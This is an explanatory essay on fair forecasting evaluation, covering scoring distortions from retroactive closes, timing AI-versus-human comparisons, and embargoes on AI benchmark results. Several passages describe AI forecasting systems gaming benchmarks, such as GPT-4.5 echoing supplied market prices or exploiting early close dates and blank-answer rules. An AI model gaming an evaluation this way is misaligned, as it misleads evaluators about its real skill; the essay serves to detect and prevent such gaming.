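Sempere and Lawsen also give a more extreme case, in which a 1% chance on the first day of a two-year question should lead forecasters to report 99.86%. That figure is wrong because the calculation enters the 1% as 1 instead of 0.01. The formula gives 88%, which is still a large distortion.

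A worked example from Metaculus shows how much a forecaster can gain by exaggerating. Alex has a 20% chance of being fired after a performance review this week, and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. This week, an honest forecaster predicts 24% and an exaggerator predicts 99%. If Alex keeps the job, both predict 5% from then on. Without truncation, the exaggerator averages 68 points on Metaculus' logarithmic scale, where higher is better, and the honest forecaster averages 36. With truncation, the exaggerator averages 48 and the honest forecaster 56.

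It's less clear how often people have exploited this. Sempere and Lawsen show one Good Judgment Open question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's probability started suspiciously high. They doubt anyone did it consciously, and one chart isn't enough evidence to tell. Good Judgment told them it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, where the other participants voted not to correct it. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

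Truncation can also make scores smaller than forecasters expect. Someone who gives 95% to an event that happens on day 10 of a 300-day question gets a thirtieth of the points they might have expected. This complaint is common enough that the *Scores FAQ* includes the question "Why did I get a small score when I was right?" With raw Brier scores, zero is a perfect score, so counting the days after the event as zero improves everyone's score on the question. This doesn't distort comparisons between people who answered the same questions, but it does make forecasters who answered different ones hard to compare. On Metaculus' main scale, by contrast, zero is the score for a forecast of 50%.

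### Metaculus' rule and its history

Metaculus allows a retroactive close only if the event's timing is unknown and doesn't affect the outcome. If a question's text specifies a retroactive close that breaks this rule, Metaculus ignores that provision when it resolves the question.

Moderators can still move the effective close back to when the outcome was uncertain. Forecasters then keep the points they had earned by then and earn none for the rest of the scheduled period. This cancels late updates without giving earlier forecasts extra weight. Tournament organizers should distinguish the two operations, because both change a close time after the fact but only one is safe for every type of question.

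In the early draft of the rule, writers of "will it happen by" questions were to set the close half to two-thirds of the way to the resolution date. Points built up steadily while a question was open, and the final forecast earned an extra 50%, or a third of the possible total. If these questions had stayed open until the deadline, forecasters could have collected that third just by noticing that nothing had happened, which is probably why the draft called for an early close. The draft also let writers specify a retroactive resolution for a count that gradually approaches its threshold, which the present rule would not allow.

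The bonus heavily rewarded late information. In the 30-day example, a Brier score with the same extra weight on the final forecast would have improved from 0.160 to 0.105, about twenty times the gain under plain time averaging. Metaculus dropped the bonus for questions closing after 30 April 2022 and multiplied all points by 1.5 to keep new totals comparable with old ones. It also dropped the advice to close questions halfway, which only the old scoring system had made necessary.

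### Forecasters who would rather be paid early

Truncation corrects how much an early Yes is worth, but forecasters can still get points sooner for Yes than for No. On a question about whether something will happen by a deadline, people who said Yes may get their points next week, while people who said No have to wait until the deadline. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on the CSET-Foretell platform who wrote of a question that could resolve No only after years, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

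Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that impatience of this kind has the same effect as the two-day retroactive close. A forecaster who values early points more in effect gives extra weight to Yes, so a proper score stops being proper. To see whether this matters in practice, they sorted Metaculus questions by hand and found 775 with a fixed date and 798 on which the event could happen early but could not be ruled out early. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% on the others.

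The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each of 202 active forecasters with their own record and balanced the topics. In their fitted model, forecasters gave an event with a 70% chance an average forecast of 70% if it had a fixed date and 79% if it could happen early. Poor calibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score on questions without a fixed date, compared with 0.0023 on the others. That difference of nearly 0.009 is close to the effect of leaking five answers in a hundred.

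I̶mpatience may not be the whole explanation, because people might simply expect too much to happen.

Hoga and Lehmann reply that the forecasts were too low on the few questions that asked whether something will *fail* to happen. That rules out a habit of saying Yes too often, but a habit of overestimating change would produce the same pattern.

Either way, their preferred remedy has little downside on short questions. The organiser asks about the state of the world on a fixed date and gives out the rewards on that date whatever happens. This can be combined with truncation by closing the question when the event occurs and withholding the points until the scheduled end. Withholding points can't stop a forecaster's reputation from rising as soon as an early Yes comes in.

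Few people will wait twenty years for a forecast to be scored. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, show how to give provisional scores to forecasts of *when* something will happen, before it happens. They compare each forecast with the time of the event or the time of the evaluation, whichever comes first, and show that honest forecasts still get the best expected score.

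### Applying the rule to AI questions

The question "Will this model's first published score exceed 80%?" may qualify for a retroactive close because the publication date is unknown and the score depends on the model, not on that date. The question writer could state that the question closes 14 days before publication. If a lab ran its test on 2 June and published the score on 12 June, the question would close on 29 May, before even the evaluation staff knew the result.

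It may not qualify, because labs choose when to publish. Suppose a strong result would end the question after 10 days and a weak one after 20, and each is equally likely. With a retroactive close, a forecast made at the start and held for the first 10 days makes up the whole score if the result is strong, but only half of it if the result is weak. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting a 67% chance of a strong result instead of the true 50%. If a lab tends to publish good results quickly and delay bad ones, the organiser should use a fixed close date and truncation.

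"Will any model exceed 80% by July?" does not qualify because, like the two-day example, it can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. The question should stay open until just before the deadline, but scoring should stop at the first qualifying publication, with the remaining days counted as zero.

Many draft questions ask both whether something will happen by a date and what the result will be, for instance "Will the lab release a model that scores above 80% by July?" It is usually better to ask separately whether the lab will release the model by July and whether its first published score will exceed 80%, because only the second question can close retroactively.

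Early close dates in a question archive can also hint at the answers. If a question about events "by December" closed in March, the answer was probably Yes. An entrant in *The Autocast Competition*, a contest for AI forecasting systems, pointed out that a model could score very well by favouring Yes whenever the close date it was given fell long before the date in the question. The organisers agreed that this gave some signal on true-or-false questions. Tests that reuse old questions should therefore show the model the scheduled close date and hide the actual one.

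### Closing at the first leak

Retroactively closing a question at the moment its result leaked causes the same distortion if one answer leaks more often than the other. There is reason to expect this, since staff have more cause to hint at a record score than at a disappointing one. In a market where Yes is cheap, insiders also earn far more by trading on a Yes than on a No.

Suppose a question is open for two days, after which a lab announces whether its model passed a threshold. There is a 50% chance that it passed. The result has a 60% chance of leaking overnight after the first day if the model passed, and a 20% chance if it failed. If the result leaks, the organiser closes the question and counts the first day's forecast for both days. On average, that forecast then makes up 80% of the score if the answer is Yes (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½) and 60% if it is No (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½). The best report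 on day one is therefore 57%, but it would be 50% if both answers were equally likely to leak.

Truncation solves this when everyone can see the leak. The first day's forecast always counts for one day, and on the second day forecasters can take into account that nothing leaked overnight. With these numbers, a night without a leak lowers the chance of a Yes to one in three, so the honest forecast is 33%.

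A secret leak is harder to deal with if the organiser discovers it only afterwards. Outsiders on day two don't know whether anything has leaked, so their honest forecast is still 50%. But the organiser will later remove the second day's forecasts if there was a leak, so those forecasts count only if there was no leak, in which case the chance is one in three. An outsider who expects this does best by reporting 33%. Voiding every leaked question would skew the remaining questions in the same direction.

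The safest close time is one that the result can't influence, such as the start of the lab's test run or a fixed number of days before a scheduled announcement. The organiser has to write the close time into the question before the question opens. If the question closes when the test run starts, the organiser also needs a way to find out when that happened.

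## Comparing AI, human and market forecasts at the same moment

When two forecasters answer the same question days apart, the later one has more news to draw on. On ForecastBench's market questions, ten days of news improved the market's score by more than the August gap between Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters. A ten-day difference in timing could therefore decide which of them ranks first.

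The later forecaster may also be able to copy the earlier one's answer. A fair test of skill must therefore have both sides forecast at the same time, with equal access to each other's forecasts.

### Two ways to date a market price

There are two ways to choose when to read a market's price. One is to count back from the event, for example to the evening before an election. The other is to count back from when the platform formally resolves the contract.

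The Iowa Electronic Markets paid out almost immediately after an election, so it hardly mattered whether a forecast's timing was counted back from the election or from the payout. Polymarket, however, settles 24 to 48 hours after the outcome becomes definitively known, and Kalshi typically takes 3 to 12 hours. Trading continues in the meantime, so the price "one day before resolution" can reflect trades by people who have already seen the result.

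One project that collects data on political prediction markets used 23,776 resolved markets from the two platforms to compare prices from before the outcome was known with the last trades before settlement. It checked how well calibrated the prices were, for example whether contracts priced at 70 cents paid out about 70% of the time. The mean calibration error was 1.3 percentage points for the earlier prices and 0.6 for the last trades. The last trades look better mostly because traders who had learned the outcome moved prices close to 0 or 100%.

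These figures come from the project's own methodology page, and the earlier prices are only approximately free of late information. For elections, the project uses the price at midnight UTC at the start of election day, which is early evening the day before in New York but around the middle of polling day in New Zealand. Court rulings and policy announcements have no election day, so the project uses the price from 24 hours before trading closed on Polymarket and 12 hours before on Kalshi, to allow for the typical settlement lag. If a contract took longer than that to close after the result, its "early" price still includes trading after the result. The true error before the outcome was known is therefore probably a little higher than 0.013.

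The page also gives a hypothetical Senate race in which the eventual winner trades at 72 cents on Polymarket and 68 cents on Kalshi on election eve. Polymarket settles 36 hours after the result, and Kalshi 8 hours after.

| When the researcher reads the price | Polymarket | Kalshi | Polymarket's lead in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election eve | 72 cents (0.0784) | 68 cents (0.1024) | 0.0240 |
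| One day before resolution, in the project's example | 95 cents (0.0025) | 85 cents (0.0225) | 0.0200 |
| One day before resolution, with the timing corrected | 95 cents (0.0025) | About 68 cents (0.1024) | 0.0999 |

The example contains a mistake. If Kalshi settles 8 hours after the result, one day before settlement is 16 hours *before* the result, when the price should still be close to 68 cents. With this corrected, Polymarket's lead quadruples only because it settles more slowly, which strengthens the project's argument.

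### Copying the crowd

Even when forecasts are made at the same time, a model that can see the market price may match the market without any forecasting skill of its own. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was still the top AI model on ForecastBench's market questions that October, ahead of several newer models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the prompts included the market's forecast and that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly.

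Models can also find a crowd forecast that nobody gave them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. If a model has read those pages, in training or through a search tool, concluding that it "matches the crowd" is circular.

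The *Financial Times* compared an AI system's forecasts of US interest rate decisions with those of the market and superforecasters, and found that the AI did about as well as the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that, according to the system's own written rationale, it relied heavily on market-based trackers for the April 2026 decision. Good Judgment competes with such systems, but the rationale suggests that the AI didn't match the market independently.

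A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasters who read the same news will often agree. It is more useful to ask whether the model adds anything to the price. One way to find out is to average the two forecasts. If *f* is the model's forecast, *m* the market's and *o* the outcome, then

((*f* + *m*)/2 − *o*)² = ½(*f* − *o*)² + ½(*m* − *o*)² − ¼(*f* − *m*)².

Averaging the market's and the model's forecasts gives a lower, and so better, Brier score than the midpoint of their separate scores, by a quarter of the squared distance between the forecasts. Suppose the market scores 0.100 and the model 0.110. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average scores 0.095 and beats the market, so the model must add information that the market price lacks. If they typically differ by only 10 points, the average scores 0.1025, which is worse than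 the market alone. If the model copies the price exactly, averaging leaves the market's score unchanged.

The AI system in the technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was slightly less accurate than the consensus price on questions from heavily traded markets, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. This gain is evidence that the system adds information missing from the price, but only if both forecasts date from the same moment. A model that forecasts a day after the researcher reads the price, or copies a newer price from another platform, will also seem to add information.

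### ForecastBench's due dates and frozen prices

On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute gives humans and AI systems the same due date but different amounts of time to prepare. In 2024, 39 superforecasters worked on the questions over nine days, while AI teams had the usual single day, which left them less time to game the benchmark. A superforecaster who answered on the second day and never updated the forecast had about a week's less news than an AI system searching the web on the due date. The ForecastBench paper nevertheless describes the two groups as facing the same information environment.

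The superforecasters also saw the "freeze value", the ten-day-old market price that AI systems get in their prompts. Dominus quotes a rationale in which one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

In the 2024 results, seeing the crowd's forecast improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107 with the same style of prompt. On questions generated from datasets, it scored 0.138 with or without freeze values.

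Some of that gain may have been circular. While a market question was still open, the institute scored each forecast by its distance from the crowd's latest forecast. A model could therefore score well by agreeing with the crowd, even if the crowd later proved wrong.

Another rule in the original design made copying even easier. If an AI system left a market question blank, the institute filled in the crowd's forecast from the due date, so that nobody would benefit from scraping market websites. An entrant could have matched the market by skipping every market question. According to Dominus, ForecastBench now fills gaps with 50% and ranks only models that answer at least 95% of the questions.

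The institute's main response to copying was to publish two leaderboards. Models on the Baseline leaderboard get no market forecasts or outside tools, while those on the Tournament leaderboard get the freeze values and can use any tools. Bastani and colleagues found that the best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year without market forecasts, compared with 0.015 on the Tournament leaderboard, where copying had already given older models good scores. They also warned that models may start looking up prediction markets without being told to, which would blur the distinction between the two leaderboards. The institute has since told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

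Dominus proposes that the Tournament leaderboard show the score an entrant would get by submitting every freeze value unchanged. On 11 August 2026 that score was 70.93 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6, so both seem to have improved on the prices they saw.

Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than "the price they were handed", and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. But this test used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the freeze value the forecasters saw. Some of the 442 may have done as well as the freeze value.

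The largest timing problem is that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024, so they and the newest AI systems have not forecast any of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's difficulty adjustment links the two groups through models that competed in between. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

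Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". That is only partly right, because they could read each other's forecasts and discuss the questions from about halfway through the nine days.

### Metaculus's professionals and bots

Metaculus avoids the two-year gap by having humans and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Its FutureEval tournaments compare ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, which are AI systems that submit forecasts automatically. Metaculus set these rules for the spring 2026 season:

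- The professionals had three days to answer each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of those three days.
- Neither side could see the other's forecasts, though the professionals could see and discuss each other's.
- Metaculus scored both sides on the forecasts that stood when the question closed.

Metaculus also chose the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer. Otherwise it might have picked bots that were merely lucky on the shared questions. Its announcement of the summer season, which began on 18 May, mentioned no change to the timing rules.

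On a yes-or-no question, the professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is like giving the actual outcome a 70% probability instead of 69.8%. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time.

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, which is like the gap between a 70% forecast and a 57% forecast. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026, and the further narrowing in the summer could easily be due to chance. The near-tie applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

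The rules stop the bots from copying the professionals and stop either side from updating after the close. They favour the bots slightly in one respect, because a professional who doesn't revise an early forecast may miss up to three days of news. The professionals have an advantage when Metaculus ranks people and bots individually, because they can read each other's forecasts. This may have helped the four of the ten professionals who beat every bot in the summer.

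Both teams can still consult other crowd forecasts, since some tournament questions come from the main Metaculus site and Polymarket or Kalshi may have a market on the same event. This is fair if everyone can look, but if both teams rely heavily on the same price, their scores will be close regardless of their own skill. Metaculus could test for this by scoring the available market prices at each question's close as a third team. The rules also can't exclude an insider who knows the outcome before the question opens.

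A live contest can't include models that don't exist yet. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) got around this by saving the evidence that AI agents found on the web while researching 1,499 questions between 21 and 27 October 2025. They later gave models this evidence and told them that the date was still the day of the research. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after the research ended, scored 0.134 using evidence that GPT-5 had gathered, while GPT-5 scored 0.149.

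This method gives an older and a newer model the same search results, but it can't remove later events from the newer model's training data. The researchers also asked for questions that would resolve from 15 October onwards, although the research began six days after that date. Anyone who repeats the method should allow only questions that resolve after the research ends.

### Checklist for a fair comparison

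- Before the questions open, choose the moment at which to compare the forecasts, and make sure that it comes before anyone can learn the outcome from a public source.
- Record in UTC when each person or model made each forecast, and when any search results or prices they used were collected.
- Read the market price at the same moment as the other forecasts. Don't count back from formal resolution.
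- Give the crowd's forecast to both sides or to neither, and check whether a model with web access could find it anyway.
- Score the market price as a competitor, and check whether averaging it with the model's forecast improves on the price alone.
- Compare people and models on the same questions from the same period. If that isn't possible, state how old the human forecasts are.

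## Restricting early access to outcomes

A comparison is unfair if one forecaster has seen the answer, even when everyone forecasts at the same moment. Closing the question before the result exists would prevent this, but the organiser may not know when a lab will run its test, or may want forecasts right up to the announcement. In that case, some people will have the result for days while the question is still open. The organiser has to limit who has access to it, for how long, and what they may do with it.

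### Working through the controls

In the earlier example, the lab finishes its test on 2 June and publishes the score on 12 June. Before the question opens, the organiser asks the lab who will learn the score and when. The figures below are invented.

| Group | People | Learns the score | Days before publication | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 12 | 2 June | 10 | 120 |
| Managers | 10 | 4 June | 8 | 80 |
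| Press office | 8 | 8 June | 4 | 32 |
| Journalists | 20 | 11 June | 1 | 20 |

The lab should draw up this list from the permissions on the results file rather than from job titles. Anyone who can open the file belongs on it, including system administrators, outside contractors who grade answers, and security engineers like the one charged in the Google case.

The next step is to shorten the list. Multiplying people by days gives a rough measure of exposure. The journalists are the largest group but account for only 20 of the 252 person-days. The managers account for 80, and most of them could probably wait.

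Publishing sooner shortens everyone's early access. If the lab publishes after three days, tells the managers and press office only on the last day, and briefs no journalists early, the total falls to 54 person-days. If each person-day carries an independent one-in-2,000 chance of a leak, which is a guess for illustration, the chance of at least one leak falls from 12% to 3%.

Anyone who still needs the result early should agree to a written embargo. It should state the exact time and time zone at which it ends, and forbid using the result as well as disclosing it. If it forbids only publication, a journalist could still bet on the result. The lab should also log who opens the results and when, in a file that those people can't edit. The log discourages misuse, and an investigator can later compare the access times with the times of suspicious forecasts.

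Finally, the organiser bars everyone on the list from forecasting. The ban should start when the question opens, not when the person learns the result. If an engineer forecasts throughout May and stops on 2 June, attentive rivals can guess that the lab has a score. The engineer's last forecast also keeps earning points, and the engineer now knows the result when deciding whether to leave it standing.

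### Lock-ups and pre-release access

Researchers have studied controls on early access most closely in official economic statistics. Agencies publish inflation or employment figures at a fixed time, and currency and bond prices respond within seconds. If the figures leak, prices may start moving in the direction the figures imply before the release.

Many agencies give journalists the figures early so that they have time to understand them and write accurate stories. In a lock-up, journalists receive the figures in a secure room, typically 30 or 60 minutes before the release, and can't send anything out until the release. Other organisations email the figures or post them on a restricted system, and rely on the journalists' promise to respect the embargo. Some governments also give ministers and officials "pre-release access" so that they can prepare their comments.

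*Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) describes how lock-ups at the US Department of Labor have failed in ordinary ways. One person used a phone that should have been in a storage container, and a wire service accidentally sent out data. News organisations installed their own computers in the room, and the department's staff couldn't verify what the machines did. The department expelled Need to Know News after realising that the outlet's business was sending data to financial firms at high speed.

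Even a secure lock-up gave the large newswires an advantage because they could send figures to high-speed traders at the moment of release, while everyone else waited for a web page to load. The department ended its lock-ups in 2020.

### Early price moves in the United States

Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can information be locked up?*, looked for informed trading during lock-ups between 1997 and 2013 and found it before surprise announcements by the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee. Traders in stock index futures bought or sold in the direction of the surprise before it was announced, but only after the lock-up had started. Someone who was merely good at predicting the Fed would have had no reason to wait for the lock-up, especially as trading was easier before it. The timing suggests a leak, although the data don't show its source.

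The estimated profits range from $4.5 million, counting only the excess of trades in the right direction, to $210.5 million, assuming that informed traders were on the winning side of every trade.

The same tests found no informed trading during lock-ups for employment, inflation or GDP figures, even though investigators had worried most about the Department of Labor's lock-up. So early access doesn't always produce a detectable leak.

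Kurov and colleagues examined more announcements. Of the 20 that moved US stock or bond prices between January 2008 and March 2014, nine had a "drift", meaning that prices moved in the right direction before the release. The drift began about 30 minutes before the release and accounted for about 40% of the total price change. The nine include two of the three GDP estimates, but only because bond futures drifted. Kurov and colleagues found no GDP drift in stock index futures either, which is where Bernile and colleagues did most of their work.

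| How journalists got the figures | Announcements | With early drift |
|---|---|---|
| No early access | 4 | 2 |
| Lock-up room | 13 | 5 |
| Embargo without a lock-up | 3 | 2 |

These counts don't show that early access causes drift, since half of the announcements without it also had drift. Kurov and colleagues do find a link after adjusting for whether federal security guidelines applied. However, every announcement under those guidelines had a pre-release, so the comparison depends on seven announcements from private organisations. All three that went to journalists early had drift, as did two of the four that didn't. This suggests a link, but the sample is very small.

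Traders can also anticipate a figure without a leak. Kurov and colleagues found that an inflation measure based on online prices helped predict surprises in the official one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) reports informed trading before US natural gas inventory figures are released, and later research attributes at least part of it to better analysis of public data.

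### What happened when Britain ended pre-release access

A policy change in the United Kingdom provides better evidence, because it changed the release procedure but not the statistics. Ministers, advisers and other officials used to receive market-sensitive figures 24 hours before the public. The number of people with early access to GDP figures grew from about ten in 2006 to around 50 by 2015, and for some statistics it passed 100. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped the practice on 1 July 2017, and the Bank of England followed later that month.

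Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, compared movements in the pound before and after the change. Before July 2017, the pound drifted ahead of three of the four ONS announcements that moved it: consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production. On average, 42% of the price movement came before the official release. For example, a typical surprise in retail sales moved the pound by about 0.22%, and 0.10 percentage points of that came early.

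After the change, the drift fell by about 94% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The price reaction at release grew by 32%. This is what one would expect if the information had stopped leaking and now reached everybody at once. Brexit doesn't seem to explain the result, because the 2016 referendum had no significant effect on the drift. Markets also didn't start reacting more strongly to economic news in general, since their reaction to two private British business surveys, which the new policy didn't affect, weakened over the same period.

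The 94% probably overstates the fall somewhat. The researchers measured the later drift against a pattern of five-minute price changes fitted to the earlier years, and part of any fitted pattern is noise that won't recur. They also had only 30 later releases of each statistic. The private surveys are an imperfect comparison because some traders received them two minutes early until April 2014, though the researchers adjusted the release time for this. Still, traders who relied on satellite images or clever models had no obvious reason to lose their advantage in the month when officials lost their access.

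Around 50 officials saw the GDP figures a day early, yet GDP had no significant drift. Counting the people with early access is an unreliable way to judge risk, because it shows only how many people could leak the figures.

The officials had the figures for 24 hours, but prices began to drift clearly only in the last 30 minutes. Waiting reduces an informed trader's risk that unrelated news will spoil the bet, and the market is busier just before a release, so the trades are harder to notice. An organiser therefore shouldn't take a stable price on the day before an announcement as evidence that the secret is safe.

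The ONS still allows early access in exceptional cases, for people who need a figure to act. A few Bank of England officials have received inflation data early when the release was due shortly before an interest rate decision. AI labs could adopt the same criterion. An engineer who has to check a score for errors needs it early, but an executive who wants to prepare a comment can usually wait.

### The leaked statement on AI extinction risk

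On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ten days earlier, a Manifold user had opened markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

Traders who didn't know about the plan quickly pushed the May market from 50% down to 10%. Then people with connections to AI research, including the user who opened the market, began buying Yes. One trader had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two others, who also bet. Some of the insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheaply. They also filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some users that there was no statement.

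The centre asked the market's creator to delete the market, because an early leak could have spoiled the launch while the centre was still collecting signatures. He sold his shares, hid comments, changed his username and removed the market from public listings, which made other users more curious. Manifold declined to delete the market, saying it had no policy of removing markets to protect secrets. It didn't know at the time which organisation was behind the request.

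Shortly before publication, the price was 59%. That gives a Brier score of 0.168, compared with 0.810 for the 10% that outsiders had thought reasonable. One of Manifold's best forecasters still lost play money on the May market. He was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he couldn't tell whether the statement would come in May or later.

One signatory was more careful. She had heard a rumour about the hour of release, so she stayed up refreshing the web page and bet only once the statement appeared. She traded at 10:06, 24 minutes before the centre announced the statement on Twitter. She didn't leak anything, but the rumour gave her a head start over everyone who hadn't heard it. The organiser has to close the question before the embargo ends to remove this advantage.

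Google had also indexed the statement by mistake before its launch, so a determined searcher could have found it. Anyone preparing an announcement should check that search engines can't index draft pages.

The centre could hardly have kept its list of signatories short, since the statement's force came from their number, but it might have told fewer of them the date. Some of the early bets were worth only about $3 in play money, so organisers shouldn't assume that people leak only when there is serious money to win. When an insider writes a forecasting question about a secret, the question reveals part of the secret.

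### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, reaching the gold medal standard. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, after three former medallists had graded the answers. Google DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, with marks from the olympiad's coordinators.

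The companies disagreed about when they could announce their results. Harmonic, another company with a system in the contest, said the olympiad's board had asked participants to hold their results until 28 July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had waited out of respect for the board's request and had since received permission to publish. OpenAI had not joined the official grading arrangement. Its researcher Noam Brown said an organiser had asked the company to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so.

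If both accounts are right, OpenAI didn't break any embargo it had accepted, but it undermined one that others were keeping. Voluntary embargoes among competitors are fragile because the first company to announce gets most of the attention. An organiser needs everybody who could produce the result, including those outside the official programme, to agree in writing on one exact announcement time.

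A forecasting platform also shouldn't assume that an embargo will hold. If a question on whether an AI would reach the gold standard had closed on 28 July, it would have stayed open for nine days after the answer was public. Questions should close when anyone first announces the result publicly, or safely before then.

### Sealed forecasts

A forecaster may want to keep a forecast private, so that rivals can't copy it, and still be able to prove later that it was written before the event. A sealed forecast allows both by using a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the text produces a completely different code. The function is designed to make it infeasible to recover the text from the code or to find two texts with the same code.

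1. The forecaster writes down their name, the exact question and the forecast, and adds a long random string from a password generator.
2. They put the whole text through the hash function and send the organiser the resulting code before the close time.
3. The organiser publishes the code with the time of receipt, somewhere that neither of them can quietly edit.
4. After the question closes, the forecaster publishes the original text, including the random string.
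5. Anyone can put that text through the same function and check that it gives the same code.

The random string matters because a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values. Without the string, a rival could hash all of them in an instant and see which one matched.

Forecasters can still cheat by sealing several forecasts and opening only the best. Someone who seals both 0% and 100% will always have a perfect forecast to open. The organiser should therefore accept only one code per person per question, and must penalise unopened forecasts. Giving them 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast, is too lenient. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who reports 100% and opens it only if the event happens has an expected score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, where lower is better. An honest 70% has an expected score of 0.21, or 0.138 if the forecaster also leaves it sealed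 when the event doesn't happen. Forecasters gain nothing by leaving a forecast sealed if unopened forecasts score 1.

A valid seal proves that the forecast existed by the time the organiser received the code, but not what the forecaster knew when making it. An engineer who opens the results file on 2 June can seal a forecast of 99% on 3 June, and the seal will still pass every check.

Labs could seal results as well. At the olympiad, a company could have published a hash of its proofs immediately after the contest, then released the proofs on 28 July to show that it already had them when it published the hash. This would have protected its claim to be first without breaking the embargo. But if a company publishes hashes only after good results, each hash reveals that the result was good, so the company would have to announce in advance that it will publish one whatever the result.

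### What US law forbids

The main US rule against insider trading on prediction markets is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC) Rule 180.1, which forbids fraud and deception in connection with swaps, futures and commodity transactions. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on secret information is illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to the person or organisation it came from. The rule's text, in FindLaw's *Prohibition on the employment, or attempted employment, of manipulative and deceptive devices*, requires traders to disclose what they know only where silence would make one of their own statements misleading.

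Applied to an unpublished benchmark score, the rule would probably work like this:

- An engineer who has promised confidentiality and bets on the score breaks the rule, because the engineer owes a duty to the lab.
- A stranger who overhears the engineer on a train and bets probably doesn't, because the stranger owes the lab nothing.
- A lab that bets on its own score is using its own information. That may be lawful, unless the lab also misleads other traders or manipulates the result.
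- An engineer who enters 99% in an ordinary forecasting tournament isn't trading a contract, so the rule almost certainly doesn't apply.

Whether the rule covers prediction markets is still in dispute. De Silva (2026) argues in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* that the rule is not ready to be used this way. Mitts and Ofir wrote that the CFTC had never applied it to such a market in a contested case, and the Maduro trial may settle whether these bets count as swaps. Prosecutors can also use wire fraud law, but only if the stolen information had commercial value to its owner. Mitts and Ofir doubt that military plans meet this requirement. An unreleased model's test results would probably meet it more easily.

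A bill in Congress, H.R. 7004, would ban federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on inside information in prediction markets. Mitts and Ofir question whether it would have deterred the trading in any of the cases they studied, which involved soldiers, company employees and private acquaintances.

### The regulator's actions in 2026

In February 2026 the CFTC published an advisory on two Kalshi customers, a political candidate and a video editor. According to the law firm Katten, the traders allegedly controlled the outcome or already knew it. Kalshi imposed the penalties, according to Charltons Quantum's *US CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory*, although Mitts and Ofir call the cases the CFTC's first enforcement actions on prediction markets. The CFTC asserted in its advisory that it could have acted itself.

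In March the CFTC urged exchanges to consult it before listing contracts that are easy to manipulate or attractive to insiders, such as bets on a particular athlete's injuries (Digital Money Box, *CFTC Proposes Its First Formal Prediction-Markets Rule*). Its June proposal covered the types of contract that exchanges may list (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*). On 4 December it approved a final rule with a two-step public interest test for event contracts (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). A listing test can keep leak-prone contracts off an exchange, but it doesn't determine who may trade the rest.

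A less prominent rule from November may do more to deter insider trading. It requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting system begins on 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. An exchange that knows its customers' names can compare them with a lab's access list. The rule won't help with anonymous wallets on platforms outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

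### Exchange, company and tournament rules

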